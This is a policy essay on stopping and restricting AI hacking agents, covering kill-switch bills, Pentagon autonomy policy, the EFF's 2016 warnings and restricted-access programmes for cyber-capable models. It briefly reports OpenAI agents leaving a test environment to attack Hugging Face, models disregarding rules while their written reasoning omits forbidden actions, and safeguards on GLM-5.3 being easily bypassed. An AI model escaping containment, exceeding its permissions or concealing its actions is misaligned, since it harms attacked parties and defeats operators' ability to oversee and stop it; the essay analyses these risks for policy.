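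People who can stop a system still need to limit what it can do before they stop it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they cannot dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. An agent that acts once a second could take 1,800 actions in that time, and thousands of agents could take millions. Operators therefore have to restrict the agents so that the worst they can do in half an hour is tolerable.

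Acting without approval is easiest to justify when the action is easy to undo. The library could let an agent disconnect the note program for ten minutes at the first sign of a leak, because a false alarm would only make readers wait briefly. It should not let the agent delete notes or enter a neighbour's computer on the same evidence. Automatic rules can do harm even when the actions are reversible. An attacker could trigger repeated false alarms to keep the program offline, and in 2016 faulty measurements led Mechanical Phish to withdraw all its patches at once.

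Advance limits are also harder to impose on a language-model agent. DARPA could ask for proof that a HACCS agent followed its rules because programmers would write both the agent and the rules in code. Engineers can write a rule into a language model's instructions, but the model may misread or disregard it, as AISI's tests showed. The most important limits therefore have to be in the network and permissions around the agent. Operators also can't rely much on the agent's explanations when deciding whether to stop it, since AISI found that models' written reasoning often omitted the forbidden action.

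### Cyberspace in US weapons policy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover cyber agents. The version reissued in January 2023 lists "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" first among its exclusions. DefenseScoop (2023) noted this exclusion in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, which also mentions a standard requiring relevant personnel to be able to audit and understand the sources behind a system. The directive does not impose that standard on programs that attack computers.

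Even if the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons had covered cyber weapons, it would not have guaranteed that a person approved each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which discusses the version before 2023, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. The directive instead required senior officials to conduct a demanding review before anyone could develop an autonomous weapon, unless the weapon was exempt, as cyber weapons were. Cyber operations are still subject to the laws of war and commanders' orders, but not to this review of autonomy before development.

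The policy may soon change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described an update as pending in July 2026. It criticized the interchangeable use of terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and listed "agentic warfare" as an emerging concept that adds to the confusion. Careless use of these terms could hide who can stop a system, since an operator who supervises an agent may not be able to overrule it.

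Military leaders want more AI in cyber operations. In September 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a plan emphasising offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. DARPA had made a similar case for its own programme in 2020, when Janes quoted one of its officials as saying that the speed of operations "demanded" AI. An offensive strategy weakens the argument from machine speed, because the side that starts an operation, unlike a defender who cannot choose when an attack arrives, usually has time to decide on its targets and limits and to test a way of calling it off.

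### Bills that would require a shutdown switch

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on stopping commercial AI systems, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face published its notice, so they wrote it before the public knew about the attack.

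The draft would require companies to maintain the technical ability to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. It would apply to a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices, and if the company offers the system to others and earns at least $500 million from it in a year.

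If the Department of Homeland Security determined that a serious incident had occurred, it could, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, order a company to take any of these steps. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. It would also have to preserve the model and its operating records so that investigators could find out what had happened. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an order.

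The draft defines some incidents by the harm they cause, such as ten deaths or $100 million in losses. It also covers interference with a lawful shutdown instruction and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The department could therefore act on a loss of control before it caused serious harm.

However, the bill might not have covered the July attack, the worst known loss of control. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for weaknesses, and the exclusion protects companies that provoke bad behaviour in order to study it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the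 draft defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left, and that some of them ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", so a court might have to settle the question.

The bill would also do less to provide information than to grant authority. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but the agents' attack on Hugging Face was over in three days. A legal power to stop a system would not ensure that anyone used it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had the power to stop the run and much of the relevant information, but they let it continue. A legal power would also do little about copies of a model that other people had already downloaded, although the draft would require the department to consider how companies make their models available.

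Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said that no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models (quoted in Roll Call, 2026, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*). The bill would close that gap for large commercial systems. It would not cover an agent that the military built and ran only for itself, because the military would not be selling access to it. The weapons directive would not cover such an agent either.

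Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a switch, but it would let the companies decide whether to use it. A company knows its own systems best and can act without waiting for an official, but it may lose customers if it stops them. Kennedy tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected and blocked it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and he proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected this as a further delay.

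Paul's worry about ordinary software applies less to the House bill because its thresholds for cost and revenue are high. But suddenly shutting down a widely used model could still disrupt hospitals or power companies that depend on it. The draft directs the department to consider that danger and suggests milder steps, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or switching its users to an earlier version.

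By late November the House bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among the House Democrats.

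## Access: the risks foreseen in 2016 and who may use the tools

A shutdown order cannot stop copies of a system that people have already downloaded, so it matters a great deal who gets the tools in the first place. The digital-rights group EFF raised this problem in an essay on the day of the 2016 final. The essay called DARPA's contest very cool and very innovative, and added that the contest "could have been a little dangerous".

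### A worm that finds its own flaws

The EFF worried about tools that find flaws, write exploits for them and launch those exploits. It did not object to machines that only search for flaws. It saw them as a small step beyond the fuzzing that Google and Microsoft already did, and thought they might help defenders catch up with attackers.

The EFF's main example was a new version of the Morris worm, a program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A modern worm might look for unknown flaws in each computer it reached and use them to spread further. The EFF thought somebody could even create one by accident.

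Many devices cannot receive a patch, so even a machine that patches as fast as the worm attacks could not protect them. Some keep their software on a chip that can be changed only through a physical connection. Others have no official channel for updates, and people keep using many more long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing fixes. A manufacturer could release a worm that repairs devices, much as Welchia's author did in 2003, but the EFF expected trouble with owners and possibly with computer-crime law. A filter elsewhere on the network could block attacks before they reached a device, but only if the traffic was unencrypted or a firewall could decrypt it. The EFF considered both to be serious security problems in themselves.

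The EFF's examples of internet-connected devices ranged from dolls and kettles to petrol pumps and traffic lights. Obscurity had protected many such devices, because a hacker might need days or weeks to break into an unpopular model of thermostat and would gain only a few devices of little use. With a tool that finds flaws in any software, the same hacker could attack every device built around a certain type of processor.

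### Precautions in proportion to risk

The EFF did not want the research to stop, and doubted that anyone could stop it. It suggested that researchers ask some questions about each tool. How hard would it be for someone with the source code to turn a patching tool into an attacking one? Which systems does the tool target, how common are they, and can their owners patch them easily? What would happen if the code leaked to a hostile state or to criminals, or if the tool escaped onto the internet?

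Precautions would then depend on the answers. In biology, some work requires only a mask and gloves, and other work requires a sealed room. For security researchers, the EFF imagined a range from encrypting their disks to working only on air-gapped computers. It also proposed a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, in 1975, where geneticists discussed how to experiment safely with recombinant DNA. Security researchers would develop their own guidelines and reassure the public that they were not proceeding blindly. The EFF preferred this to outside regulation because it thought the researchers themselves could best deal with the risks of their work.

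In its 2016 essay, the Electronic Frontier Foundation saw no need for extra precautions yet, because the field was young, its researchers were few and experienced, and tools built for DECREE would need major changes before they could attack ordinary software. Three days later, Morris (2016) covered the essay for Fortune in *Automated Hacking Dangerous, Warns Electronic Frontier Foundation*, a headline that overstated the foundation's alarm.

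### What the builders released

DARPA described its purpose as defensive. It wanted systems that could defend against attacks as fast as attackers launched them (DARPA, 2014). Walker regarded the finalists as early prototypes, and the agency published the code they had written. Legitimate Business Syndicate, whose human tournament used the same format, promised in *2016 DEF CON CTF Final Scores* (2016) to release its complete record of the game and the source code of the game engine and challenges. Such material let others study the contests, as fuzyll did with DARPA's raw data.

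Shellphish went further and published the source code of Mechanical Phish, the machine that had ranked first in attack. It was already an attacking tool, though it worked only on DECREE programs.

ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a commercial product for testing software, so it can refuse customers it distrusts, whereas Shellphish could not control who downloaded its code. Mayhem could not increase its own hacking abilities in 2016, but in the company's podcast Vamosi asks how anyone could stop a system that did.

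The strongest reason to release such tools is that many defenders would otherwise go without them. An intelligence agency can build its own tool for finding flaws, but a volunteer who maintains the library's note program probably can't. Other researchers can also check and improve published code. And keeping a tool secret achieves little if many other people could build the same one, as the EFF believed.

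The main argument against releasing a tool is that release is irreversible and may help attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker can use a new tool as soon as it works, but a defender who finds a flaw with it still has to write a patch, test it and get people to install it. In 2016 openness was the better choice, because researchers could learn from the code immediately, while attackers had to do a good deal of engineering before they could use it.

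### The EFF's questions applied to language models

That engineering is now largely unnecessary. A language model that can find and repair flaws can usually also exploit them if the user words the request differently, and sometimes even the wording is the same. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The library's programmer might send this request before repairing the note program, and so might a thief who had copied the code.

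Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Browser makers can patch flaws quickly, but many connected devices still can't be patched that fast. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, an industry source named Gallagher argues that cheap attacking tools threaten old security cameras, door controls and heating systems more than office computers, because owners rarely patch these devices and often lose track of them.

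A leak would also be worse than in 2016. Someone with a copy of a language model's weights, the numbers its developer sets through training, can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Mechanical Phish's code was of little use to people who did not understand it, but a stolen language model could help the thief use it.

The risk of escape is harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet, but their models still ran on the company's computers, so OpenAI could stop them once it understood what was happening. The EFF's worm would have to carry a model with it or stay connected to one. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte each, they would take up 320 gigabytes, far too much for a thermostat. A worm that relied on a remote model would be easier to stop, because defenders could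 cut the connection.

### Restricted access in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both limited who could use their most capable hacking models. OpenAI announced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Its ordinary safeguards, including automatic monitors for suspicious activity, had been obstructing honest security work, so it offered fewer restrictions to users whose identity and trustworthiness it could establish. Security teams that needed still more capable or permissive models could apply to an invitation-only programme. They still had to obey rules against stealing data, creating malware and testing systems without permission. In April, OpenAI wrote in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". In June, it made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and permissive, according to Axios'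 *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

Anthropic was stricter at first. When it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). In October, it opened a larger programme for security professionals, with three levels of access.

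These programmes judge the user because the request reveals little. DARPA's referee could check a submission's effect without considering who had sent it, but OpenAI and Anthropic have to trust an approved user not to misuse the model or lose control of the account.

Z.ai instead delayed the public release of GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August. Two weeks later it released the weights for anyone to download. According to the reporters Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools, which a few companies with closed models would otherwise control.

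Z.ai added safeguards to GLM-5.3, including screening for risky requests and training to reject malicious tasks. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), reports that simple techniques got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the weakness is hard to dispute, because anyone who downloads a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The previous version, GLM-5.2, had hardly any safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that it refused none of the offensive hacking tasks set by the safety group SaferAI.

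### Export controls on Anthropic's models

The US government intervened more abruptly than the EFF had wanted. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic described the order as a directive to suspend all access to them. The models became available again on 1 July. Lawfare, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), calls the government's approach a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

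The order took effect because Anthropic could cut off its users' access to the models. But it shut out defenders along with any attackers, and it did not affect models from other countries, such as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released that same month.

### How far behind the open models are

Restricted access gives defenders a head start that ends when a comparable open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, becomes available. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated open-weight models' lag at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, reported a similar lag in October. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the lag had broadly held. Raschka's *How Far Behind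 Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found a lag of only about three months, but it measured general ability.

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones, a simulated company network | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |
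| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three newer simulated networks | About 5 months, counting to the release of the weights |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

AISI trusts its short tasks more than its simulated networks because it has many more of the tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model that gets stuck in a network lacks hacking skill or just loses track of what it is doing over a long job. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

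The most important head start is the one Anthropic tried to give defenders with Mythos Preview. On 2 June the company expected many other developers to have similar models within six to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights around the end of August, less than three months after that forecast and less than five months after the launch of Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues treat the two models as similarly capable. However, Epoch AI's estimate of a six- or seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with models from early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it may not have fully caught up. Even so, five months is a reasonable estimate of how long defenders had before attackers could download a model close to Mythos Preview.

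### How defenders used the time

Large software companies used those months to find and fix flaws. According to Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Such companies can patch their own code without waiting for anyone else.

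Open-source projects often depend on volunteers, and their repairs took longer. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. By 22 May, it had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of patches for 97, according to a mailing-list message hosted by Openwall (2026). On its public dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counts 5,087 reported flaws and 629 patches. The share patched had doubled, but only to 12 per cent. At the rate of those five months, maintainers would need almost four more years to patch the rest, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

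That calculation is probably too pessimistic, since some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. By November, though, people had reviewed only a fraction of the 37,966 possible flaws Anthropic's models had found, and a patch protects only the users who install it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier found the May figures suspicious because maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and he objected that outsiders had to take Anthropic's data on trust. A more ordinary explanation for the low number is that many reports were recent and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, Anthropic's restrictions delayed attackers by less than five months, because attackers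 already had equally good tools.

Patches can also help attackers, as Epoch AI's Firefox test showed. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3's fastest attempt took 12 hours. The model failed against Chrome, despite around $100,000 of spending on computing. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could also learn from patches to Windows, whose source code is not public. If defenders use their head start to publish many fixes, they therefore need to deliver them quickly.

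Experts disagree about how much harm followed the release of GLM-5.3. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) revisits Lambert's argument, made a few weeks after the release, that little had changed and that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become downloadable in April. After "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, Lambert still largely defends his view, but he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for such a costly adjustment. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence of harm, because defenders searching harder would also have found more flaws. Attackers were certainly experimenting with AI agents. In August, before Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, Axios reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

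A browser maker was able to repair hundreds of flaws and send the fixes to its users within five months, but most of the open-source projects on Anthropic's list could not do the same in that time. Glasswing had reached only about 200 organisations by June, and Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need such tools. More time would help understaffed projects, particularly if someone paid for people to review reports and write patches. The owner of a thermostat that cannot receive updates would still have to replace it or take it off the internet.
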